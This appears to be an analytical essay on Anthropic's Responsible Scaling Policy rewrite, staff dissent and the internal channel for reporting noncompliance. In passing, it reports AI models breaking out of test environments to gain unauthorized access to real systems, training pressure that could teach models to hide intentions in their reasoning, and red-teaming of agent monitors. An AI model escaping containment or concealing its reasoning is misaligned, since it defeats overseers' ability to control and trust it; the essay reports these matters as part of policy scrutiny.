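That last remark bears indirectly on version 3.0, because Anthropic argued for the rewrite partly by saying that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. If Coxon is right that staff exaggerate the threat from rivals, that argument is weaker than Anthropic believes, but he does not seem to have drawn this conclusion himself. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) did put the two subjects together, with a photo caption saying that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control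 the risks. The caption was the newspaper's own description and did not report anything Coxon had said.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

Hubinger, by then head of alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon that people at the company believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. As Stanciuc reports, he also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

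Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, made similar comments in a personal capacity. Nolan quotes him as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers could nudge AI systems toward better behavior but had no reliable way to align them.

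These admissions are not objections to the policy. Hubinger, for example, told critics that the old approach no longer made sense because regulation was unlikely, and later that year told the public that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. A person can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still think Anthropic was right to drop its pause commitment. Karnofsky and Thomas both supported the rewrite, arguing that it would reduce risk.

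### What happened next

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that public attention to the risks surged, then grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

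Dario Amodei published a plan to slow AI development that autumn and committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic had also taken some voluntary steps to slow down. Eadicicco reported one of them the same day, a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

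The sequence of events does not establish that Coxon's resignation led to the pause. Almost twelve weeks passed between his post and the November essay. During the summer, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Either development could have persuaded the company to slow down even if Coxon had stayed. Anthropic had also announced in April, before he arrived, that it would limit its first Mythos-class model to selected partners.

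Amodei explains the company's need to slow down by pointing to how fast AI is progressing. He does credit workers with influence over other companies. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies much more interested in the practice. Employees might put the same pressure on Anthropic by threatening to leave, but this extrapolates from his argument, and he does not say that it happened.

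Nolan comes closest to crediting employees directly, in describing an earlier episode. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Nolan writes that Anthropic and OpenAI later took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions, "partly in response" to the growing concern that the letter expressed. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* describes a narrower measure, saying the companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The unauthorized actions were an obvious reason for either step, but the episode is still some evidence that collective pressure from employees affected what Anthropic did several weeks before Coxon resigned.

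No source appears to credit employees with the November pause. The pause also did not require a policy change, because version 3.1 had already stated explicitly that Anthropic was free to pause. The latest known version of the policy predates Coxon's departure, so although Anthropic has slowed down since the autumn, it has not restored any of the commitments it had removed.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

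The employees who comment in public are unlikely to be typical. Some of those who defended version 3.0 had helped write scaling policies or had vouched for them to critics, which gave them a particular reason to explain themselves. Other employees may have decided that arguing on LessWrong or X was a waste of effort. Even Hatfield-Dodds, who was willing to defend the policy, doubted that further public engagement would be a good use of his time and energy, which suggests that colleagues with mixed feelings had little reason to join in.

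An employee with objections also has more to lose. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause may not prevent people from raising such concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. These terms protect someone who says that losing the pause commitment is dangerous, but they do not release staff from ordinary confidentiality duties, which could cover unpublished drafts and what colleagues said in meetings. A critic could therefore be free to criticize the revision but unable to describe the internal argument that would show whether employees influenced it.

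Money discourages resignation more than it discourages speech. Coxon told Axios that employees' stock begins to vest after six months at the company, and that he left two months too early to receive any. Most others who have resigned from AI companies over safety had worked there for years, and their stock had presumably already vested. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic might be worth nearly $2 trillion when it went public. An employee who disliked version 3.0 could have lost a fortune by leaving in protest, and anyone who already owned stock had a reason not to damage its value.

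The lack of public dissent is some evidence that the staff agreed with the rewrite, but it does not prove it. The July letter shows that some Anthropic employees will sign a public call for caution without resigning first, and there was apparently no similar letter about the pause commitment. But asking the whole industry for new tools is easier than accusing one's own employer of breaking a promise. Employees who had seen the drafts for months had also had time to object privately, and they may have felt that the argument was over by the time Anthropic published the policy.

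## How the channel for reporting noncompliance works

In February 2026, Anthropic strengthened its rules for handling noncompliance reports, which staff may file anonymously. But staff can still report only breaches of the policy in force, so they can't use the channel to object to a revision just because they think it is a mistake.

### From a promise to published rules

Anthropic promised a reporting process in the first version of the policy, from September 2023. Williams and Freund note that it also committed in that version to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). By 2024, the company was telling outsiders that it had recently set up a policy that let employees report concerns to the RSO anonymously.

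Readers on LessWrong welcomed this but wanted details. One asked who handled the anonymous complaints, what conduct they could be about, and what would happen if so few people could have known about the problem that the report would identify its author. An employee answered that in practice they would just post a concern in whichever Slack channel seemed most appropriate, and that people occasionally did this. Posting in Slack doesn't work for someone who needs to stay anonymous, but if that employee's approach is typical, the number of formal reports understates how often staff raise questions about compliance.

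In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to investigate any reported potential breach, protect reporters from retaliation, and provide a way to escalate reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. It kept the detailed rules private until December 2025. It then revised them, released the new version to staff in February 2026 and, according to Anthropic's update log, posted it publicly on 24 March. The public copy was out of date for several weeks.

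### What happens to a report

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules, described the December version within days. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees who wanted to stay anonymous used NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. Reports went to the RSO, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the RSO's behavior.

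The RSO then decided whether to investigate, and updated the board periodically. This discretion is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in version 2.2, which was still in force, to investigate any reported breach. Perhaps Anthropic meant only that the RSO could set aside reports that did not allege a breach. Every reporting system needs to screen out such reports, but here the RSO might well be screening reports about their own decisions.

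The February rules removed much of the discretion. Anthropic wrote the main duties into version 3.0 of the policy and left them unchanged in version 3.4.

| Step | December 2025 rules | February 2026 rules and version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipient | The RSO | The RSO or an alternative, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO |
| Report about the RSO | The president | A choice of leaders; version 3.0 requires a board member among the recipients |
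| Investigation | At the RSO's discretion | Anthropic must investigate promptly |
| Updates to the board | Periodic | Quarterly |
| Informal questions | No separate route | A separate route, which does not by itself start an investigation |

If an investigation confirms a breach, Anthropic must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It must also document every report and what it found. The quarterly updates cover both substantiated and unsubstantiated reports, which makes it harder for the RSO to hide a complaint. For example, a director who notices three dismissed reports about the same team can ask why.

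If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly, and it "may" also tell the public. A purely procedural breach would probably not qualify. If Anthropic forgot to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a revision, for example, the board could learn of the resulting report in the next quarterly update, and the public might never learn of it. The reporting clause does not entitle the trust to notice. Since version 3.2 the trust has received regular briefings on matters related to Risk Reports, but Anthropic does not list noncompliance reports among their subjects.

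Version 3.0 does not require Anthropic to tell the person who filed a report about the outcome. An anonymous reporter who hears nothing cannot know whether the company fixed the problem, found no breach or never investigated. To find out, they would have to file again or ask around, which could reveal who they are.

The informal route lets employees who are unsure whether a rule applies ask without accusing a colleague of anything. But if the person who answers wrongly says that everything is fine, nobody has to investigate, and the board may never hear of the concern. This risk is lower if the people who take these questions suggest a formal report when they hear something serious.

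Outsiders cannot check whether the February rules meet version 3.0's requirement about the board. Anthropic redacted the names of the leaders who can receive a report about the RSO, so the public copy does not show whether any of them is a director. If an employee may choose a leader who is not a director, the company would also have to pass the report to a director. Staff, who need the names to make a report, can presumably see them.

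The requirement is easier to meet because the director can be a member of management. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, have both served on the board. Anthropic may have kept the similar promise in version 2.2 by sending reports to the president.

### Three cases from May 2025

The channel covers only breaches of the policy, and this limit is easiest to see in the days around version 2.2. From 14 May 2025, that version excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 Security Standard had to protect against. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. The detailed reporting rules in use that month are not public, so the three hypothetical cases below assume that those rules resembled the ones Anthropic published in December.

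On 13 May, an engineer sees the draft footnote. She thinks it is reckless to stop promising protection against colleagues who have access to the model weights, so she files a report. Version 2.1 is still in force, and it allows Anthropic to propose amendments. The RSO can properly close the report, because drafting a weaker rule doesn't break the existing one.

Her case would be stronger if Anthropic had skipped a step, for example by planning to put the change into effect without the board's approval. It would be stronger still if she knew the company could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the weapons threshold. The ASL-3 standard would then already apply in its wider form, and she could report that nothing would stop an engineer in her position from stealing the weights.

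But even that report would probably come too late to achieve much. An investigator could still confirm the 13 May breach in June, after the text had changed, but the obvious remedy would then be to build a protection that the policy no longer required. Her report could make a practical difference only if it led someone to delay the revision, and no known rule suspends a revision while a report is pending.

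On 15 May, a second engineer reads the published version and objects to the same footnote. He has even less basis for a noncompliance report, because the policy now allows what he objects to. He could report a flaw in how Anthropic adopted the change, or a breach from before 14 May, but his complaint is that the rule is too weak.

Suppose instead that he learns his colleagues count staff at a cloud provider as "insiders" under the footnote, while he believes the word covers only Anthropic's own employees. His complaint does allege a breach, and the same question caused a public argument six months later. But his report would go to the RSO, who could use the power to resolve unintended ambiguities and rule that the colleagues were right.

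Employees who object to a revision without alleging a breach can use a different channel. On its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes three channels for staff with safety concerns: an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, the anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the policy, and a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting safety improvements. The forum looks like the natural place to argue against a revision, but the hub does not mention any duty to investigate what people post there or to pass it on to the board.

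On 23 May, the day after the release, a third engineer finds that one system holding the weights of Claude Opus 4 has no limit on outgoing data, although the company's plan for meeting the standard requires one. The channel exists for discoveries like this, but a missing control is not automatically a breach, because since version 2.0 Anthropic has defined the standard by the overall protection it requires. The engineer has to argue that the gap leaves the model vulnerable to attackers the standard covers.

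If the missing control would have stopped only colleagues with authorized access, Anthropic can answer that the 14 May revision removed such people from scope. But the control missing here, a limit on outgoing data, also slows down criminals who have broken in from outside, so this noncompliance report should still be valid.

The report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who had approved the release with the chief executive only about a day earlier. If the RSO investigated and confirmed the gap, Anthropic would have to close it or fall back on the interim measures and restrictions in version 2.2. In principle, a well-founded report could have led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Opus 4 from the market.

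If the engineer made the same discovery today, they could report it to someone other than the RSO, Anthropic would have to investigate promptly, and the board would learn of the report within about three months. But Anthropic now has fewer obligations that a report could help enforce. In version 3.0, it promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections but adds that "specifics may change". When its practice departs from a Risk Report's description, it can comply by tracking the deviation and reporting it later, though it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. It has no general duty to withdraw a model whose protections fall short.

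Anthropic strengthened the channel in the same month that it removed many of the duties employees could have used it to enforce. The remaining duties are mostly procedural, and some are easy to check. For instance, staff can see whether more than six months have passed since the last Risk Report. They may also notice if the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and its redactions would prevent readers from assessing its conclusions. Anthropic points out that many employees receive the full text and can raise concerns, but the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust decides whether the redactions are extensive enough to require a review.

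### The officer's overlapping jobs

The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes revisions to the policy, interprets it and approves releases, so a report about any of these duties goes to someone with a stake in the outcome.

The RSO may well be the best person to receive reports of honest mistakes by other people. A security engineer who finds a serious gap wants to reach someone who understands the policy and can order other teams to fix the gap, and an outside lawyer could do neither quickly.

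The channel works much less well when the RSO made the decision in question. A report that a model lacks required protections implies that the RSO was wrong to approve its release, and a report that the company is misreading a footnote may challenge the RSO's own interpretation. Version 3.0 does not settle whether such reports "concern the conduct of the RSO", whose duties include making judgment calls on what the policy means. If they do, a large share of serious reports should reach a board member, but very few will if the phrase covers only personal misconduct, such as hiding test results.

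The February rules partly solve this by letting employees choose who receives a report, so they no longer have to persuade anyone that the RSO has a conflict of interest before taking it elsewhere. The quarterly updates help too. But version 3.0 requires only that one alternative recipient be an executive outside the RSO's chain of command, and that person may also have wanted the release to go ahead.

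The policy does not name the RSO. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as RSO from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024, when Anthropic was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work. AIWI still named Kaplan as the RSO in December 2025. No later public confirmation is known, so it is unclear whether he still holds the post a year later. He defended the policy's rewrite in TIME in February 2026, but he could have done so as either RSO or chief science officer.

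Kaplan was therefore almost certainly the RSO in May 2025. Under the policy's procedure, he and Dario Amodei would have proposed the narrower footnote and decided whether Anthropic met the revised standard. Kaplan would also have received any report that it did not. There is no evidence that he mishandled a report, but if he had wrongly dismissed one, the board would have had little chance of noticing under the December rules.

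Daniela Amodei, the alternative recipient under those rules, had conflicts of interest of her own. She is the chief executive's sister and the wife of Karnofsky, who was by then leading the work on version 3.0. An employee who believed in January 2026 that the RSO was neglecting the old policy while colleagues prepared to replace it would have had to take that complaint to her. The longer list of recipients in the February rules may have fixed this, depending on whose names are redacted.

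### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

AIWI gave the December rules a favorable preliminary verdict. It rated only how open Anthropic had been and left the quality of the protections for a later evaluation. It noted that four of the six major AI companies had not published their rules. OpenAI had published its rules in October 2024, after a series of scandals, and AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

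Anthropic mostly deserves that credit, though it was under some pressure. AIWI itself had been campaigning for publication since July, with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies. A California law on whistleblowing at AI developers was also about to take effect, although it did not require Anthropic to publish these rules.

AIWI was more impressed by Anthropic's commitment to check that the rules work, through continuing monitoring and both internal and external reviews. It said no other leading AI developer had publicly promised this, but acknowledged it did not know what Anthropic would measure. It wanted the company to publish how many reports it receives, how many people choose to stay anonymous, how often people who report problems suffer retaliation, and how satisfied they are with the process. Anthropic had previously given METR some information about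 the channel's use, but only informally.

The share of anonymous reports would be especially useful. If nearly everyone reports anonymously, staff probably do not trust the promise to protect them. A low number of reports is harder to interpret, since it could mean that Anthropic rarely breaks its policy, that employees settle problems on Slack, or that they are afraid to report.

The rules cover only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct, including violations of the law, under policies it had not published, and AIWI also could not tell how the two sets of rules fit together. Anthropic wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy reporting rules for employees and board members, but these rules also seemed to let research partners and outside evaluators file reports. AIWI wanted to know which ones.

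The most important uncertainty was whether the law protects employees who report noncompliance internally from retaliation. Anthropic wrote that it considers these reports legally protected, but AIWI could not identify the basis for this. The doubt is reasonable because whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct or public dangers, and breaking a voluntary policy is not necessarily either. Employees who lost their jobs over a report might have to rely on the company's promise.

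AIWI also had a general reason for caution. In 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the victim had first reported internally. This does not show that internal reporting is that dangerous, because about 75% of the people behind the commission's successful cases in 2021 had also gone to their employer first, and an employer can hardly punish someone for a complaint it doesn't know about. The figure is still a reason to value anonymity, particularly on a small team where the details of a report could identify its author.

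### Protection under California law

In the 2024 LessWrong discussions, someone asked where an Anthropic employee could report noncompliance outside the company. An employee replied that it was unclear why a government would get involved in a private organization's voluntary commitments. California has since partly answered the question with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

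The act forbids large AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act, or activities that pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude many engineers.

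SB 53 also requires these developers to run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the response, which version 3.0 does not require. They must also share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anthropic adopted quarterly board updates within two months of the law taking effect. The law may explain that change, although in its log Anthropic attributes the revision only to expanding the channels and bringing them into line with version 3.0.

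To comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. This is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as its voluntary view of best practice. A developer must follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, so an employee who reports a breach of that framework is reporting a violation of the law. Breaking the scaling policy is a violation only if it also breaches the framework or another part of the act.

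If SB 53 had applied in May 2025, the engineer who found the missing control would have had the best claim to its protection, provided it covered her job. The two who objected to the footnote would have had to show that they reasonably believed the change itself created a specific and substantial danger. Even then, the law would have protected them from retaliation but would not have required Anthropic to keep the old text. A developer can also weaken the framework that SB 53 requires if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

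## Whether a report has ever visibly changed an outcome

No staff report is publicly known to have led to a correction, a delay, a public notice or a change to the policy. No such case appears in the policy, its changelog, Anthropic's log of updates, the published accounts of employees and critics, or METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A brief mention could have been missed in the 2026 Risk Reports, the system cards or the share prospectus, because they are long. The closest known case is a set of shortfalls that Anthropic admitted in October 2024, but it said its own review had found them.

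### The shortfalls Anthropic admitted

On 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic wrote that it had checked how well it had followed the first version of the policy and found four ways it had fallen short of the policy's exact requirements.

Anthropic had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy, although on one reading it should have revised the policy too. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. In one subject, which it did not name, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

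Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It said it used the three extra days to improve the tests, and that the new autonomy tasks measured the relevant ability better than the old ones. Both explanations are reasonable, and few companies would have voluntarily disclosed a three-day delay.

Anthropic dealt with the missing techniques by changing its practice, and began tracking such gaps systematically. It rewrote the ambiguous passage about the autonomy test. It responded to the late evaluations and the buffer issue by relaxing the rules in version 2.0. It also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better process for tracking compliance.

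If an evaluator had filed a noncompliance report about the missed deadline, Anthropic could have confirmed the breach and responded as it did, by allowing itself twice as long. The report would then have changed an outcome, but by weakening the policy. Staff who report that the company can't keep a rule also supply evidence that the rule is unworkable, whether or not they want it relaxed. A published count of confirmed reports would therefore not show whether the channel had made Anthropic more careful. Readers would also need to know what the company did about each one.

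Anthropic wrote that its internal Capability Report disclosed the missing techniques, so the employees who wrote up the tests had put the problem on record. They did this as part of their ordinary jobs, however, and Anthropic did not describe anyone as having reported a breach.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a looser parallel. Anthropic had already changed the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 of the policy, basing it on whether a model can replace scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its models might give dangerous groups significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. They may not have met the old one either, since it required the potential for much greater damage.

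Based on changes like this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects the company to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, a staff report that relies on the letter of the policy will achieve little unless colleagues also think the danger is real.

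### Asking on Slack

In a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, an Anthropic employee gave the fullest description of how staff raise concerns. Asked how the anonymous channel worked, the employee said they first had to search the company's internal links because they could not remember the right one. The search led to a two-page policy and a link to an outside reporting platform, which staff could also open from a personal device or after leaving the company. Anyone who filed a report would get a random password to log back in and add information or exchange messages.

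The employee stopped at the empty text box to avoid filing a nuisance report. In practice they would have raised a concern on Slack, usually in a channel open to the whole company. For a restricted project, they might have used a private channel, or messaged the team's leader if they had no access to it. Colleagues occasionally raised "just wanted to check" concerns this way, and the employee was very confident that the company would welcome more serious ones too.

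Raising concerns informally could easily be the most effective way to enforce the policy. If an engineer asks whether a planned test will miss its deadline, a colleague can reschedule it in time. Nobody files a report, so the Responsible Scaling Officer has nothing to investigate and the board has no reason to hear of it. The company also has no breach to admit later. The reporting channel could therefore have no recorded successes even if staff correct the company every week.

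But the account comes from one person and concerns small questions. This employee also said they would be comfortable criticizing Dario or Daniela Amodei to their faces, which many people would not be. Slack is least useful to someone who thinks a senior colleague has knowingly broken a rule.

Employees also need to know about a problem before they can raise it, and finding out has become harder. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff. It explained that some information was both important to its risk assessment and sensitive enough to need tighter internal restrictions, especially as the company grew.

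The same discussion contains a rare example of a staff suggestion about the reporting rules. At the time, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to Daniela Amodei on the board's behalf. A reader wanted a way to reach a director other than her or her brother. The employee agreed this made sense and promised to suggest it. The rules Anthropic published in December 2025 still sent such complaints to her, and the February 2026 rules were the first to offer a choice of leaders. The suggestion may have helped bring about that change, but if so it took well over a year, and Anthropic has not connected the two.

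### The one disclosure about the channel's use

Anthropic's only known statement about how much staff use the channel is limited to sabotage risk, the risk that its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. When METR reviewed the company's assessment of that risk in 2025, it asked whether there had been any whistleblowing about the assessment or the documents it relied on, such as the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

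The answer doesn't cover most of what staff might have reported by then. It would exclude complaints about late evaluations or about the company misapplying its weapons threshold. If an engineer had reported in May 2025 that colleagues could steal the model's weights, the answer would probably exclude that too, since the report would concern theft by people. The answer also doesn't address concerns that employees raised on Slack.

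METR does not describe any attempt to check this answer. It did try to test Anthropic's answers to a separate list of technical questions by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, but METR had completed only one interview when it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's review also led to a visible correction. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its intentions from people who read that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its assessment. Outsiders can follow this sequence because METR was free to publish it, subject to a check for confidential information.

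Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team criticized the same assessment in its own review, and METR saw a draft. The team was assigned to review the assessment, so this was not a noncompliance report, but internal review may be a more promising way for employees to change what Anthropic publishes. A reviewer can object to weak reasoning without showing that anyone broke a rule.

AIWI has asked Anthropic to publish regular figures on the use and results of its whistleblowing system, and says Anthropic would be the first AI company in the world to report on both. A table on AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, marks all six major developers "No" for publishing outcomes. The table appears to predate Anthropic's publication of its rules, because it lists only one company as having published any.

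### Reviews that could settle the question

Version 3.4 of the policy commits Anthropic to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, and to commissioning a third party about once a year to assess whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The third party could check whether Anthropic had followed its own rules for handling reports.

The outside review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer might confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had investigated a report without asking whether the officer was right to dismiss it. Anthropic also does not promise to publish the result. No completed third-party review appears in Anthropic's update log from October 2024 to May 2026, and no findings from one are publicly known. The company may have commissioned such reviews and kept them private, as the policy allows.

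METR published several reviews of Anthropic's work in 2026, including one of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This work tests Anthropic's safety claims and defenses, not how it handles complaints. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz reports that it had not requested one for the August report. He thought it should at least request one for the next report.

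The August report shows how little outsiders can learn about where a correction came from, even when Anthropic is candid about the mistake. According to Mowshowitz, the company disclosed that for almost a year it had not applied its biological weapons filters to some contractors' traffic, because that traffic was labeled for internal use. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

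An employee who noticed the label could reasonably have argued either that this broke the policy or that it didn't. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include these filters, but since version 2.0 the policy has allowed different safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users. Mowshowitz does not explain who found the gap, so the discovery could have come from a routine audit, a question on Slack or a formal report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic redacted another incident from the public version.

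### Allegations from outsiders

The known public accusations that Anthropic broke its policy, or an earlier promise in it, came from people outside the company. In 2025, Garrison Lovely made one about the missing definition of ASL-4, and Oliver Habryka made another about security at the company's cloud partners.

The most detailed accusation about version 3.0 followed in April 2026. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argued that the company had probably missed a deadline for analyzing the risks of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

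Version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model affected its latest Risk Report when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It also required such a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal deployment posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 takes effect; Anthropic deploys Mythos internally |
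| Some weeks before 7 April | Launch partners begin using Mythos |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and publishes its risk discussion |
| 26 May | Version 3.3 changes the rule on such discussions |

The stronger half of the accusation concerns the partners, which included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that many of them had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations. In the system card, it gave its duty when it releases a significantly more capable model as its reason for discussing risk, which suggests it regarded the April release as a public deployment. The author saw no principled reason why access for 40 organizations should count if earlier access for some of the world's largest technology companies did not.

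A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that the public can use the model, and since the public could not, Anthropic never triggered the duty. On this view, Anthropic might have copied the passage in the system card from an earlier one, or drafted it while it still planned a general release. Another commenter, tired of this kind of defense, complained that Anthropic repeatedly implied a commitment and then relied on the literal text when people tried to hold it to one.

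The commenter's reading is closer to ordinary English, but the author has better evidence of how Anthropic understood the rule. A breach is therefore plausible but unproven. Anthropic is not known to have answered the accusation publicly.

The author was less sure about the internal deployment. Anthropic had described the risk from misaligned behavior as very low but higher than for earlier models, and it is unclear whether the extra risk was "significant". The timing was even harder to judge because the policy set no deadline for deciding whether Mythos qualified. Anthropic's discussion was about two weeks late if it had decided on the first day that Mythos qualified, but on time if it decided on 8 March or later.

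The author did not think the delay mattered much for catastrophic risk, but worried about what it would mean if Anthropic could not follow its own checklist. The company may later have to make much harder judgments under similar pressure.

An employee could have used the same argument much more effectively than the outside critic, who could piece together the dates only after Anthropic had published its discussion. Staff who arranged the partners' access knew in March that it had begun. A report then could have led Anthropic to publish the discussion earlier or get a ruling on what "public deployment" meant. It is not known whether anyone inside Anthropic raised the question.

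In version 3.3, seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had refined its approach to these discussions. Version 3.0 had compared a new model with the last Risk Report or the company's public models. By version 3.4, Anthropic compared it with every model whose risks it had publicly analyzed, which fixed a smaller problem the author had raised about the wording. Even if the criticism prompted this revision, Anthropic still does not define public deployment or set a deadline for deciding that an internal model qualifies, the two ambiguities at the center of the dispute.

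Someone in another LessWrong thread, *joanv's shortform*, asked whether the internal release of Mythos would have violated the previous version of the policy, and whether this would be a willful violation in spirit. Anthropic deployed the model on the day the new version replaced the old one, so an employee with the same suspicion could have reported only what happened before that day, such as training the model without the required safeguards.

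### What the silence could mean

Perhaps nobody has ever filed a report. Most employees may find the company compliant, or raise their doubts on Slack and get a satisfactory answer. Or employees may have filed reports that the company investigated and found mistaken. The company has no reason under the rules to announce these, although the board should now hear of them each quarter.

Anthropic may also have confirmed one or more reports and fixed the problems privately. Public notice is optional even for a material safety risk, so an employee could have stopped a dangerous release with the directors' full knowledge, and outsiders might never find out.

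Anthropic's other disclosures make it somewhat less likely that an employee's report ever dramatically changed an outcome. The company admitted the 2024 shortfalls and the contractor error, both of which were embarrassing. A case in which an employee spotted a problem and the company listened would be more flattering, so Anthropic had some reason to disclose one if it existed. But crediting a staff report could expose the person who filed it, and a company that takes anonymity seriously might describe the mistake without saying how it was found.

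The most likely explanation is that formal reports are rare and staff settle most questions informally. The 2024 account of Slack and Anthropic's answer to METR are consistent with this, but both are weak evidence, and neither covers the period since the February 2026 rules took effect.

Anthropic should by now have the figures to settle much of this. If it has kept to the schedule in version 3.0, its board had received about three quarterly updates by December 2026. Publishing an annual total of reports would be unlikely to identify anyone, and for each confirmed report the company could also say whether it changed its conduct or the rule.
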